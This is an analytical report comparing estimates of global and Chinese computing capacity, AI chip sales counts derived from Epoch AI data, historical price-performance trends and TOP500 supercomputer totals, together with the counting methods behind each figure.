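The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, published a world total for 2020 in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021). Two Chinese-language editions, *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2022年）* (2022) and *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023年）* (2023), give totals for 2021 and 2022. A renamed edition, *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), gives the total for 2023. The unit is the exaFLOPS (EFLOPS), or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

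| World capacity in EFLOPS, converted to 32-bit | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 313 | 369 | 440 | 497 |
| AI | 107 | 232 | 451 | 875 |
| Supercomputing | 9 | 14 | 16 | 25 |
| Total | 429 | 615 | 906 | 1,397 |
| Growth of total, as published | 39% | 44% | 47% | 54% |

General capacity grew by 13% to 19% a year between 2020 and 2023, while AI capacity grew by 94% in both 2022 and 2023. Growth in total capacity also sped up after 2020. CAICT estimated that it averaged 30% a year from 2016 to 2020 and 39% a year from 2016 to 2023.

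"General" here means ordinary servers with CPUs, a much narrower category than the general-purpose computers in the 2007 inventory. CAICT's 2021 edition explicitly excludes personal computers, phones and other devices outside data centers, and the later editions also count only servers, AI servers and supercomputers. The totals therefore omit most of the graphics chips in the AI Impacts estimate. This may be why CAICT's total for 2022 is less than a quarter of the AI Impacts figure for early 2023.

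CAICT estimates server capacity by multiplying each of the last six years' shipments by the average performance of that year's machines and adding the results. Supercomputer figures come mainly from the TOP500 list, a ranking of the world's fastest systems. For AI capacity, CAICT counted accelerator chips in the 2021 edition and AI servers in all later ones, so the 117% growth in AI capacity between 2020 and 2021 comes from comparing two different counts. The switch seems to have had little effect on the total, since the published growth of 44% for 2021 implies a 2020 total of about 427 EFLOPS, close to the 429 EFLOPS in the earlier edition.

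According to the appendix to the latest of these editions, CAICT measures servers in 32-bit arithmetic, AI servers in 16-bit and supercomputers in 64-bit. It converts everything to 32-bit for the world totals. The conversion rate affects the size of AI capacity relative to ordinary servers. Because AI capacity is growing faster, the rate also affects the growth of the total. The separate growth rates for servers and AI servers are safer to use, provided that CAICT kept its conversion rates constant.

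CAICT's figures for China depend heavily on which machines they include. For 2023, it gives 435 EFLOPS based on equipment shipments, but also quotes an official figure of 230 EFLOPS for computing infrastructure such as data centers. The shipment figure had grown by 44% in a year, and the infrastructure figure by 28%.

### China's jump from 90 to 788 EFLOPS

China had 280 EFLOPS of computing capacity at the end of 2024, including 90 EFLOPS for AI, according to figures from its industry ministry reported by China Daily. In August 2025, vice minister Xiong Jijun said that AI capacity had reached 788 EFLOPS by the end of June. People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) presented this as a significant increase. If the increase were real, China's AI capacity would have grown almost ninefold in six months.

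The number formats differ. The National Data Administration's report on digital development in China, *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), labels the total of 280 EFLOPS as 32-bit. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reported Xiong's figure without a number format, but Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) labels it as 16-bit.

Estimates from the market research company IDC show that most of the jump cannot be real growth. The journalist Gu reported that IDC put China's AI capacity at 725 EFLOPS for 2024, up 74% in a year, while general capacity grew by 21%. The mid-2025 figure of 788 EFLOPS is only 9% higher. Even at 74% a year, AI capacity would have grown by about a third in six months. A change in counting method must therefore account for a factor of roughly 6.6 to 8.

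The older method also fits the government's target. An official plan, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated into English, called for more than 300 EFLOPS in 2025, 35% of it for AI. That is about 105 EFLOPS for AI, which would be a sensible goal if the country had 90 but not if it already had more than 700.

Number format alone may explain a factor of 6.6 to 8, depending on how officials rated the chips. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the speed, so switching from 32-bit to 16-bit would turn 90 EFLOPS into only 180. But AI chips have separate circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), and these are many times faster than their ordinary arithmetic units. *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, a 2023 post in the newsletter The Chip Letter, lists Nvidia's H100 at 26 trillion operations per second in ordinary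 64-bit arithmetic, which suggests about 52 trillion in 32-bit. The chip's matrix circuits are rated at 756 trillion in 16-bit. Switching from ordinary 32-bit ratings to 16-bit matrix ratings could therefore have raised the total eightfold or more without any new chips.

Coverage may have changed as well. Using equipment shipments, CAICT had already estimated China's 2023 AI capacity at 289 EFLOPS after conversion to 32-bit, three times the official figure for 2024. The jump therefore comes almost entirely from a change in how officials count. Number format probably accounts for most of that change, but the published figures do not separate its effect from that of wider coverage.

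The official figure has since doubled again, to 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Tao notes that IDC had projected 1,037 EFLOPS for that date and 2,782 for 2028. China may have built capacity faster than IDC expected, or the counting may have changed again. IDC's growth rates are a better guide to the pace in 2024 than the official totals because they compare two years within one series. They are also close to CAICT's rates for 2023, when China's AI capacity grew by 62% and its general capacity by 17%.

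### Rough recent totals and idle machines

The Chip Letter gives a rough world total for 2023 in 64-bit arithmetic, the usual format for scientific work. The 500 fastest supercomputers had 5.2 EFLOPS. For the public cloud, the author assumed 30 million servers totaling 15 EFLOPS, admittedly a wild guess, and added as much as 10 EFLOPS for older GPUs. Nvidia expected to ship 550,000 H100s that year, which would add 14 EFLOPS, more than half the estimated capacity of the existing public cloud.

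With the H100's matrix rating, the same 550,000 chips provide about 400 EFLOPS, compared with less than 50 for everything already installed, so new capacity is eight times the old instead of about half of it. This comparison overstates the H100's advantage, because the author only doubled the speed of the installed machines, although Nvidia's older A100s have matrix circuits too. The 400 EFLOPS is also nearly as much as CAICT's total for the world's AI servers grew in 2023, which suggests that CAICT rates AI chips much lower.

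The Chip Letter leaves out consumer devices, on the grounds that combining billions of phones and PCs for one purpose would be impractical. The economist Brad DeLong includes them in a May 2026 blog post, *Well, I Can Hammer the CPUs & the GPUs & the NPUs*. He guesses that the world total is about 10²² operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. He based this on his own desktop computer, which can perform roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second, and his sense that it has about one hundred-millionth of the world total, not on a count of devices.

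DeLong's historical comparison contains an error that would greatly exaggerate growth. He attributes to Hilbert and López a world total of 10¹⁷ operations per second for 2006, but their total for 2007 was about 2 × 10²⁰. Reaching DeLong's 2026 figure of 10²² from the mistaken total would take growth of 78% a year. From the correct total it takes 23% a year, though the 2026 figure is a guess in a different unit.

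DeLong thinks most of this capacity sits idle in pockets and on desks. He guesses that data centers and other heavily used systems have 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, or 4% of the total, but do about 80% of the real work. If those systems were busy all the time, the other 96% of capacity would be running at about 1%. Naik cites a similar estimate by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, that people used 0.1% to 1% of the capacity of home computers. Hilbert and López's estimate of 6% to 9% is higher because it is based only on hours of use.

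DeLong's 4% is almost certainly too low. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so his figure for all heavily used systems equals 200,000 H100s, less than half the number Nvidia expected to ship in 2023 alone. By 2026, data centers must have held a larger share of the world's capacity than he supposed, and idle phones and PCs a smaller share.

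## Counts of AI chips from sales records

Dividing spending by price works better for counting AI chips than for counting all the world's computers. A few companies design nearly all AI chips, most of them publish their revenue every quarter, and each sells only a few models at a time. The main unknowns are how much revenue came from each model and what buyers paid for it.

### From revenue to chip counts

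For Nvidia, Epoch AI calculates the number of chips of model *i* sold in a quarter as

$$N_i = \frac{R \times s_i}{p_i}$$

where *R* is Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware, *s* is the model's share of that revenue and *p* is its average price. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the revenue comes from Nvidia's accounts, which separate computing from networking equipment. Computing revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023, $38.9 billion in the next and $102.3 billion in the one after. The shares come mostly from executives' remarks to investors, and the prices from press reports and analysts.

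The entry for Nvidia's B200 chip in the first quarter of 2025 shows how this works. The B200 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which brought in $11 billion in the fiscal quarter that ended on January 26. In the next fiscal quarter, Blackwell made up nearly 70% of Nvidia's roughly $35 billion in computing revenue, or almost $25 billion. Epoch AI assumes that chips sell at an even rate within each fiscal quarter, so it counts about 29% of the earlier quarter's sales and 70% of the later quarter's as falling between January and March. The total is roughly $20 billion after a small deduction for software. Epoch AI puts the price of a chip at $33,000 to $42,000. Dividing $20 billion by $37,000, near the middle of that range, gives about 540,000 chips, close to the 520,940 in Epoch AI's table.

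The table also gives a range of 444,056 to 608,605 chips, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model's results. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the price. At $42,000 a chip, the count would be about 12% lower, and at $33,000, about 12% higher. Each B200 counts as 2.53 H100s, so the entry comes to 1.32 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.12 to 1.54 million. Most entries are less certain than this one, and Epoch AI gives a typical range of a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

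One Nvidia disclosure allows a direct check of Epoch AI's model. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put sales outside China at 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million Blackwell chips. The model had 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100-equivalents, Huang's figures total about 11.6 million and the model's 10.7 million, a difference of 8%.

### Estimates for the other designers

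Google buys its TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts its estimate from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom sold $12.2 billion of AI semiconductors in its 2024 fiscal year, and about two-thirds of that was for custom AI chips. Subtracting purchases by Meta, the other main customer, leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

Neither Google nor Broadcom publishes the price of a TPU. Epoch AI estimates it by adding up the cost of the parts and dividing by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

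AMD reports combined revenue for its AI chips and server processors, so Epoch AI estimates the AI chips' share for most quarters. AMD did disclose that its AI chip revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts' estimates. Most put 2024 sales of Huawei's main AI chip at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported 200,000. Epoch AI used 400,000 and assigned 100,000 to each quarter, so the table doesn't show how Huawei's sales changed during the year.

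The largest known error in these counts was in the estimate for Amazon. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated, largely from evidence about Amazon's data centers, that the company had received 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips over the previous two years. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times the disclosed number, but correcting it lowers the world total by only about 4%.

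The table below gives the additions for the third quarter of 2025, the last complete quarter in Epoch AI's January 2026 version of the data. Amazon's figure predates the correction.

| Designer | H100-equivalents added | Share | Records begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.37 million | 61% | Early 2022 |
| Google | 0.80 million | 20% | Late 2022 |
| Amazon | 0.39 million | 10% | Early 2024 |
| AMD | 0.20 million | 5% | Early 2024 |
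| Huawei | 0.13 million | 3% | Early 2024 |
| Total | 3.89 million | | |

Epoch AI later added Cambricon, a Chinese designer that sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025. Each counts as about a quarter of an H100, so together they add less than 1% to that year's sales. The data still omit the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, along with those of Intel and several startups. Epoch AI thinks the omitted designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI capacity. The data also leave out gaming graphics cards, though some people use them for AI.

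### Nvidia's installed stock since 2019

The growth factor of 2.3 comes from an older Epoch AI estimate that used a different method. Epoch AI started with a list of known data centers and the Nvidia chips in each. At estimated prices, these chips accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's data center chip revenue, so Epoch AI scaled up the chip counts to match the full revenue, assuming that the unknown data centers had bought the same mix of chips. It then multiplied the number of chips of each model by that model's speed in 16-bit arithmetic and removed chips that had probably failed, based on an average life of five years.

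The estimated stock of chips had a total computing capacity of 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2024, equivalent to about 4 million H100s. Its estimated growth rate is 2.3x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.2x to 2.5x. The estimate is still 2.3x if chips are assumed to last an average of three or nine years instead of five.

This interval is narrow because it reflects only which data centers are on the list. A larger problem is that the older estimate's growth in individual years doesn't match the newer sales records. In the older estimate, the stock of Nvidia chips grew 2.6x in 2022, only 1.7x in 2023 and 2.7x in 2024. The sales records instead show a surge in 2023, with Nvidia's quarterly sales rising 5.8x between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023.

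Much of the disagreement is over Nvidia's A100 and closely related chips. In the older estimate, their capacity grew by 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s between early 2022 and early 2023, equivalent to about 1.7 million A100s. The sales records show only 730,000 for 2022, but they omit January.

Nvidia's revenue fits the lower number better. If all $11.3 billion of computing revenue in that fiscal year had come from 1.7 million A100s, each would have cost less than $7,000, but reported prices were $10,000 or more. The older estimate therefore probably overstates the capacity added in 2022, which makes growth in 2023 look too slow.

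The two sources agree more closely about the end of the period. According to the sales records, Nvidia sold 3.5 million H100-equivalents between early 2022 and September 2024, and chips from before 2022 would bring the total closer to 4 million. The older estimate's 2.3x is therefore a reasonable average for 2019 to 2024 but a poor guide to any single year.

### Growth of all designers since 2022

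Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x a year for the growth factor of 3.3, or a doubling every six to eight months. It calculated the interval from the scatter of quarterly sales around its trend line, not from the uncertainty in each quarter's chip counts.

That uncertainty matters less for growth than for totals. If Epoch AI's price estimates were 20% too high in every quarter, every count would be too low by the same proportion and the growth factor would be unaffected. The growth factor would be wrong if the error changed over time, for instance if Epoch AI overestimated H100 prices during the 2023 shortage but not afterwards.

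Epoch AI announced a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It released the data on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), but sales had passed 15 million during the summer of 2025. The quarters in the table add up to 12.6 million by the end of June 2025 and 16.5 million by the end of September. Lowering Amazon's figures reduces the September total to about 16 million.

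Cumulative AI chip sales had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This total tripled during 2025, while annual sales were 2.7 times those of 2024. The total grew slightly faster than annual sales because it was still catching up with the surge in sales that began in 2023.

Not all of these chips were running at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. If the whole industry sped up in the same way, operating capacity grew faster than the capacity sold. With a stock that triples every year, eliminating a three-month delay would give a one-time increase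 in operating capacity of about a third.

### How missing chips affect the growth rate

The sales records begin in 2022, so the cumulative total excludes AI chips sold earlier. This greatly exaggerates the total's early growth, from 0.28 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2022 to 1.57 million at the end of 2023, or 5.6x.

The older estimate of Nvidia's stock, about 330,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2021, allows a rough correction for the missing chips. Adding them to the totals at the start and end of each period reduces growth from 5.6x to 3.1x in 2023, from 4.4x to 3.8x in 2024, and from 3.3x to 3.2x in the year to September 2025. By then, the missing chips were about 2% of the total. Counting retired chips also has little effect on recent growth, because they too are a small share of the total.

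The 3.3x comes from quarterly sales, not the running total, so the missing early chips do not affect it directly. It is affected when new designers are added to the records. AMD, Amazon and Huawei all first appear in the first quarter of 2024, although all three had sold or installed AI chips before then, and adding them makes sales appear to jump.

Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because these designers had less than 10% of total production at that point. Their share of cumulative sales since 2022 was 9%, but the trend line follows quarterly sales, and they had 25% of those in the quarter when they entered. In a separate analysis of who owns AI chips, Epoch AI used only 2024 and 2025, because it tracks Google's TPUs only from 2023 and totals based on less than a year of earlier sales are unstable.

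Fitting the same kind of line to the table's figures for a constant set of designers shows the size of the effect. The fits below leave out any quarter that Epoch AI marks as incomplete for the designers included, except Google's partial first quarter, which is used in the top row of the middle column.

| Period of the fit | All designers, as they enter the records | Constant set of designers |
|---|---|---|
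| Q2 2022 to Q3 2025 | 3.9x | 3.3x (Nvidia) |
| Q1 2023 to Q3 2025 | 3.8x | 3.4x (Nvidia and Google) |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | 2.7x | 2.7x (all five) |

New entrants raise the growth factor by about 0.4 to 0.6 when the fit begins before 2024. Another way to correct for them is to fill in the missing quarters. If AMD, Amazon and Huawei had the same combined share of sales throughout 2022 and 2023 as at the start of 2024, and Google's sales were the same size relative to Nvidia's in 2022 as in early 2023, the fit for the longest period also falls from 3.9x to 3.3x. Their shares were probably smaller in the earlier years, as Epoch AI believes, so the true figure is likely between 3.3x and 3.9x.

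Epoch AI's own uncorrected figure is 3.3x rather than 3.9x, perhaps because it includes incomplete quarters. The last quarter of 2025 contains only 1.5 million H100-equivalents, compared with 3.9 million in the quarter before, because Nvidia's published accounts stopped in October and AMD had no entry yet. Including the partial quarters at both ends of the table lowers the fit to 3.4x. If Epoch AI did include them, the resulting error roughly canceled the error from making no correction, and 3.3x is close to what a constant set of designers gives.

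The estimated growth rate depends more on the starting date than on which designers are included. Nvidia's quarterly sales grew by 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022, then multiplied almost sixfold in a year. A trend line that starts in 2022 includes this whole surge, while one that starts in 2024 misses it. The quarterly figures are below the line for the full period from mid-2022 to early 2023, above it for the next eight quarters and below it again in mid-2025. A single growth rate fits this curve badly, so the 3.3x figure is a poor basis for projecting sales beyond 2025.

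### The slowdown since 2023

Growth in additions slowed from about 6x a year in 2023 to the 2.5x that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026. Changes in coverage did not cause the slowdown, since it also appears in Nvidia's sales alone, which grew 5.8x in the year to the last quarter of 2023 and about 2.8x in the following year.

New chip designers enter the totals partway through the comparison, which partly hides the slowdown in 2024. Total sales grew 3.6x between the last quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2024, while the combined sales of Nvidia and Google grew 2.9x.

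Growth may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI finds that the evidence is not statistically significant. Any slowdown could partly reflect a lull between two generations of chips. Nvidia has begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it in its accounts for the period ending in July 2026.

The surge of 2023 looks like an exception, and growth of 2.5x a year looks closer to the earlier rate. In the older estimate, Nvidia's installed stock grew between 2.1x and 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2021. Those figures depend on incomplete records, but they contain no evidence that AI capacity was growing 3.3x a year before ChatGPT.

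In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow about as fast in 2026 as in 2025, when it tripled. The one-year growth it published in November was slightly lower, at 2.6x. At that rate, the stock would grow from 16 million H100-equivalents in September 2025 to about 42 million a year later. If sales over those twelve months were instead 2.5 times those of the previous twelve, the stock would reach about 44 million.

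Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI counts as 2 million H100-equivalents. For a year earlier, the table lists 780,000 TPUs and 0.8 million H100-equivalents. Capacity grew 2.5x while the number of chips barely changed, because Google had moved to more powerful TPU models.

### An estimate from chip production

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in early 2025 as background to a scenario about the future of AI, estimates growth in the world's total AI compute differently, using the number of chips produced and the performance of each chip. It forecast that production would grow 1.65x a year and chip efficiency 1.35x, for combined growth of about 2.25x a year.

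The forecast started from a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Epoch AI's figure of 6.9 million for the end of 2024 but close to its 9.6 million for the end of March 2025. One year of growth at 2.25x would bring the stock to 22.5 million, compared with Epoch AI's 20 million for the end of 2025. The two methods agree fairly well on the size of the stock, to within about 10% to 45% depending on the date, but less well on growth. On Epoch AI's figures, the stock tripled in 2025, so if the forecast's starting total was too high, its growth rate was too low for that year.

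AI 2027 and Epoch AI also both put the growth of AI capacity since 2024 well above twofold a year. Their agreement is more useful for the total than for the growth rate, because AI 2027's 2.25x was a prediction, while Epoch AI's figures describe actual sales.

### From 2012 to 2018

No published estimate appears to cover AI chips for the whole period since deep learning took off in 2012. Epoch AI's table of the stock of Nvidia chips starts in late 2012, but its rows are blank or zero until 2017. It lists no capacity for Nvidia's K20 family, for example, although the Titan supercomputer alone had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs from that period.

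The first positive figures are not much more reliable. The table begins with 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the first quarter of 2017, all from Nvidia's Volta generation, which Nvidia did not announce until May of that year. The stock then grows about ninefold during 2018. Some of that growth was real, because Volta was Nvidia's first generation with circuits dedicated to the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. But Epoch AI began collecting data center records systematically in 2019, and for earlier years it looked only for the 20 largest clusters. Growth before 2019 may therefore largely reflect which machines it found. Epoch AI starts its own trend line in 2019.

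Few companies sold chips specifically for AI in those years, so better records would only partly solve the problem. Researchers often trained neural networks on gaming cards, while many of Nvidia's data center chips went into supercomputers for physics and climate science. Nvidia's data center revenue is available from 2015, but it doesn't show what buyers used the chips for. Only a tiny share of the many graphics chips that could run a neural network in 2012 were actually used for AI, so a count for that year depends heavily on whether it includes the rest.

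The choice of starting stock has a limited effect on the average growth rate over a long period. Over the twelve years to 2024, a tenfold difference in the starting stock changes the yearly growth factor by about 21%. A factor of 2.3 would become 1.9 if the starting stock were ten times as large, or 2.8 if it were a tenth as large.

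## Moore's law, price-performance and supercomputer lists

Sales records show how much capacity buyers added, but not whether they spent more or got more for each dollar. The two causes multiply:

$$\text{growth factor of capacity bought} = \text{growth factor of spending} \times \text{growth factor of price-performance}$$

Price-performance is computing capacity per dollar. If spending doubles in a year and price-performance rises by half, buyers get three times as much capacity. The logarithms of these two factors add up to the logarithm of the total, so they can be used to divide the growth between the two causes. Here ln 2 is 63% of ln 3, so extra spending accounts for 63% of the growth and price-performance for the rest.

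Price-performance does not measure technology alone, because prices include the seller's profit. In a shortage, chips can improve while a dollar buys no more capacity than before. The formula also describes purchases rather than the total installed stock, although the two grow at nearly the same rate when growth is fairly steady over a decade or two.

### Nordhaus's price of computation since 1850

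The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest record of price-performance in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). It covers the prices and speeds of 253 computing devices, from 19th-century calculating machines to the PCs of 2006. His unit of computing power is a person calculating by hand, who takes about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

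No single test suits every machine over so long a period, so Nordhaus linked several measures together. For the earliest devices he used the time to do an addition, and assumed that machines without built-in multiplication would multiply by repeated addition. For computers from the 1940s to the 1970s he relied mainly on a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND, which combines memory, word length, calculation time and the time to read and write data. For later machines he used test programs, including Dhrystone and SPEC.

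Chaining together different measures over a century and a half could have let errors build up, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. A colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. By this test the machine was 470 billion times as fast as a person, only 15% above the chained index's figure of 410 billion.

Nordhaus calculated the cost per computation by spreading each machine's price over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding estimated operating costs. Adjusted for inflation, this cost fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of the fall came after the mid-1940s, when electronic computers replaced mechanical calculators. The table shows growth in price-performance, converted from Nordhaus's rates of price decline.

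| Period | Log growth rate | Growth factor per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | 1.01 | Over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 0.451 | 1.57 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 0.425 | 1.53 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 0.363 | 1.44 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 0.216 | 1.24 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 0.743 | 2.10 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 0.608 | 1.84 | 14 months |

Price-performance grew fastest between 1985 and 1995, when it more than doubled every year. Nordhaus gives the rate as 74% a year, but his percentages are logarithmic, and the ordinary growth rate is 110%. He could not explain why progress slowed before 1985.

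The measured growth rate depends on the test programs. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose 1.86x a year on Nordhaus's index and 1.68x a year on WorldBench, a set of everyday PC tasks. Both rates are well above the 1.41x a year of Moore's law. Nordhaus points out that computing costs had already been falling fast for two decades when Moore made his forecast in 1965.

### Transistors, clock speed and energy

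Transistor counts have kept close to Moore's law. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion, which is growth of 1.41x a year over 51 years.

Growth in the number of transistors on a single piece of silicon has slowed since the mid-2010s. Nvidia's P100 had 15.3 billion transistors in 2016. Its B200, announced in 2024, has 208 billion, split evenly between two pieces of silicon joined in one package. The count grew 1.27x a year per piece of silicon and 1.39x a year per package. Nvidia stayed close to the old rate partly by using more silicon per chip, which costs more and takes up more factory capacity.

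Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, stopped rising much earlier. In Nordhaus's sample, the typical speed rose by about a third each year, from 8 million cycles per second in the 1980s to 182 million in the 1990s and 1.8 billion in 2000–2006. A desktop PC that he priced in late 2005 ran at 3 GHz (3 billion cycles per second). Two decades later, the main processors in the world's ten fastest supercomputers ran at 1.55 to 3.1 GHz, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

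Growth in single-core processor performance slowed in stages, because designers could still get more work out of each clock cycle. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* puts the growth rate at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 3.5% after that. Designers have since used most of their extra transistors for parallel cores and arithmetic units. These suit neural networks, so AI chips kept improving quickly after ordinary processors slowed.

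Energy efficiency has followed a similar course. Jonathan Koomey and three colleagues found in 2011 that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, which is growth of 1.56x a year. Koomey later found that after 2000 it had doubled about every 2.6 years, or 1.31x a year. If the electricity supply is fixed, computing capacity can grow only as fast as efficiency improves.

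### Price-performance of AI chips

The computing capacity a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated this from the sales and prices of 24 chips, in constant 2025 dollars. For each quarter, it divided the combined performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid for them.

Epoch AI measured performance in bit-operations, meaning operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that doubles its speed only by using numbers half as long gains nothing on this measure. The 49% figure therefore leaves out most of the benefit of shorter number formats.

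Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly chose the H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The three-year trend includes only one change of chip generation, so it is a weak guide to the long-run rate.

An earlier Epoch AI study of GPUs, based on 32-bit arithmetic, covers a longer period. Operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for all GPUs and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, or growth of 1.33x and 1.40x a year. These rates are close to Moore's law and well below Nordhaus's rates for computers after 1985.

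Measured growth in price-performance depends on how number formats are counted, as two Nvidia chips released nine years apart show. The GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and does roughly 200 times as many bit-operations per second. Each dollar therefore buys about 37 times as many bit-operations, a growth of 1.49x per year. But the GB300 can use 4-bit numbers, while the P100's shortest fast format was 16-bit. If operations are counted equally regardless of bit length, a dollar buys about 148 times as many, a growth of 1.74x per year, though only for work that tolerates 4-bit numbers.

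The average also reflects who sells the chips. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which doesn't include a profit margin as large as Nvidia's. At those prices, Google's TPU v6e gives nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. When a company switches from Nvidia's chips to its own, measured price-performance rises even if neither chip has improved.

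### The TOP500 list since 1993

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest known supercomputers twice a year since June 1993, and no other record of large machines is as long and consistent. Owners run a program called High Performance Linpack, which solves a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, and submit the speed their machines reach.

The 500 machines on the first list had a combined speed of a little over 10¹² FLOP/s. The total grew by about 1.84x a year for two decades, to 2.23 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in June 2013. Since then it has grown by only 1.40x a year, to 1.957 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in November 2026 (翁 2026, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*).

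Growth in the speed of the fastest single machine slowed as well. Nordhaus calculated that the record speed rose by 87% a year between 1993 and 2006. Over the following 20 years it rose by about 57% a year.

Growth picked up for a while in the mid-2020s. According to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, the total rose from 8.21 exaflop/s in June 2024 to 18.74 two years later, which is growth of 1.51x a year. But a single machine can change the total substantially. TOP500 gives a rise of 3.75 exaflop/s for the first half of 2026, of which 2.2 came from LineShine, a new Chinese supercomputer that entered the list in first place. In the second half of the year the total rose by only 4.4%. The November list has 27 new machines, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever recorded "by a wide margin".

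### What the list misses

Many of the largest AI machines have never appeared on the TOP500 list, because submission is voluntary and the owners have little reason to interrupt paid work to run the Linpack benchmark. Microsoft's Eagle, seventh in June 2026, is an exception. It scored 561 petaflop/s with about 14,400 H100s, or 39 trillion operations per second per chip. xAI's Colossus is not in the top ten, but at the same rate per chip, the 200,000 chips it had in March 2025 would score about 7.8 exaflop/s, more than the five fastest machines on the list combined.

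The list also omits some Chinese machines. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* counts 40 Chinese systems in an edition that predates LineShine's debut, with the largest ranked only 24th, and says the list "dramatically understates" China's capacity. LineShine's debut at the top of the list supports this.

The list also understates how well the machines it includes run AI, because it ranks them by 64-bit arithmetic. A related test, HPL-MxP, allows lower-precision numbers for most of the calculation. On this test, SoftBank's CHIE-4, which uses Nvidia's B200 chips, runs 24 times as fast as in 64-bit. LineShine, which has no AI accelerators, runs only 3.6 times as fast and drops from first place to fourth.

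The top 500 total also doesn't measure the stock of supercomputing capacity in use, because an older machine's capacity leaves the total when a new machine pushes it off the list, even if its owner keeps using it for years.

The TOP500 total thus covers mainly large scientific machines, along with some AI systems. AI chips already supply much of its growth. The Next Platform (2025) counted 21 machines that pair Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 with Intel processors, and found that they provided 47% of the performance added in November 2025. The slowdown since 2013 is real for publicly listed supercomputers, but it is weak evidence about the growth of all large-scale computing.

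### The largest AI supercomputers

To fill this gap, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). They searched company announcements, news and the TOP500 for machines with AI chips and at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time. To estimate growth at the frontier, they fitted trends to the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating.

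The performance of these machines in 16-bit arithmetic grew 2.5x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4x to 2.7x. The number of chips per machine and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6x a year. Typical AI chips improved more slowly, 1.28x a year in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.38x in 16-bit. Pilz and colleagues think chip performance grew faster in leading machines because they use the best chips available rather than average ones.

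Hardware costs grew by 1.9x a year after inflation, so price-performance must have grown by about 2.5 / 1.9, or 1.3x a year. This is close to the 1.33x to 1.40x in Epoch AI's older study of GPUs. In log terms, about 70% of the growth in the leading machines came from larger budgets. Their power use doubled each year while performance per watt improved by 1.34x, so most of the growth also required more electricity.

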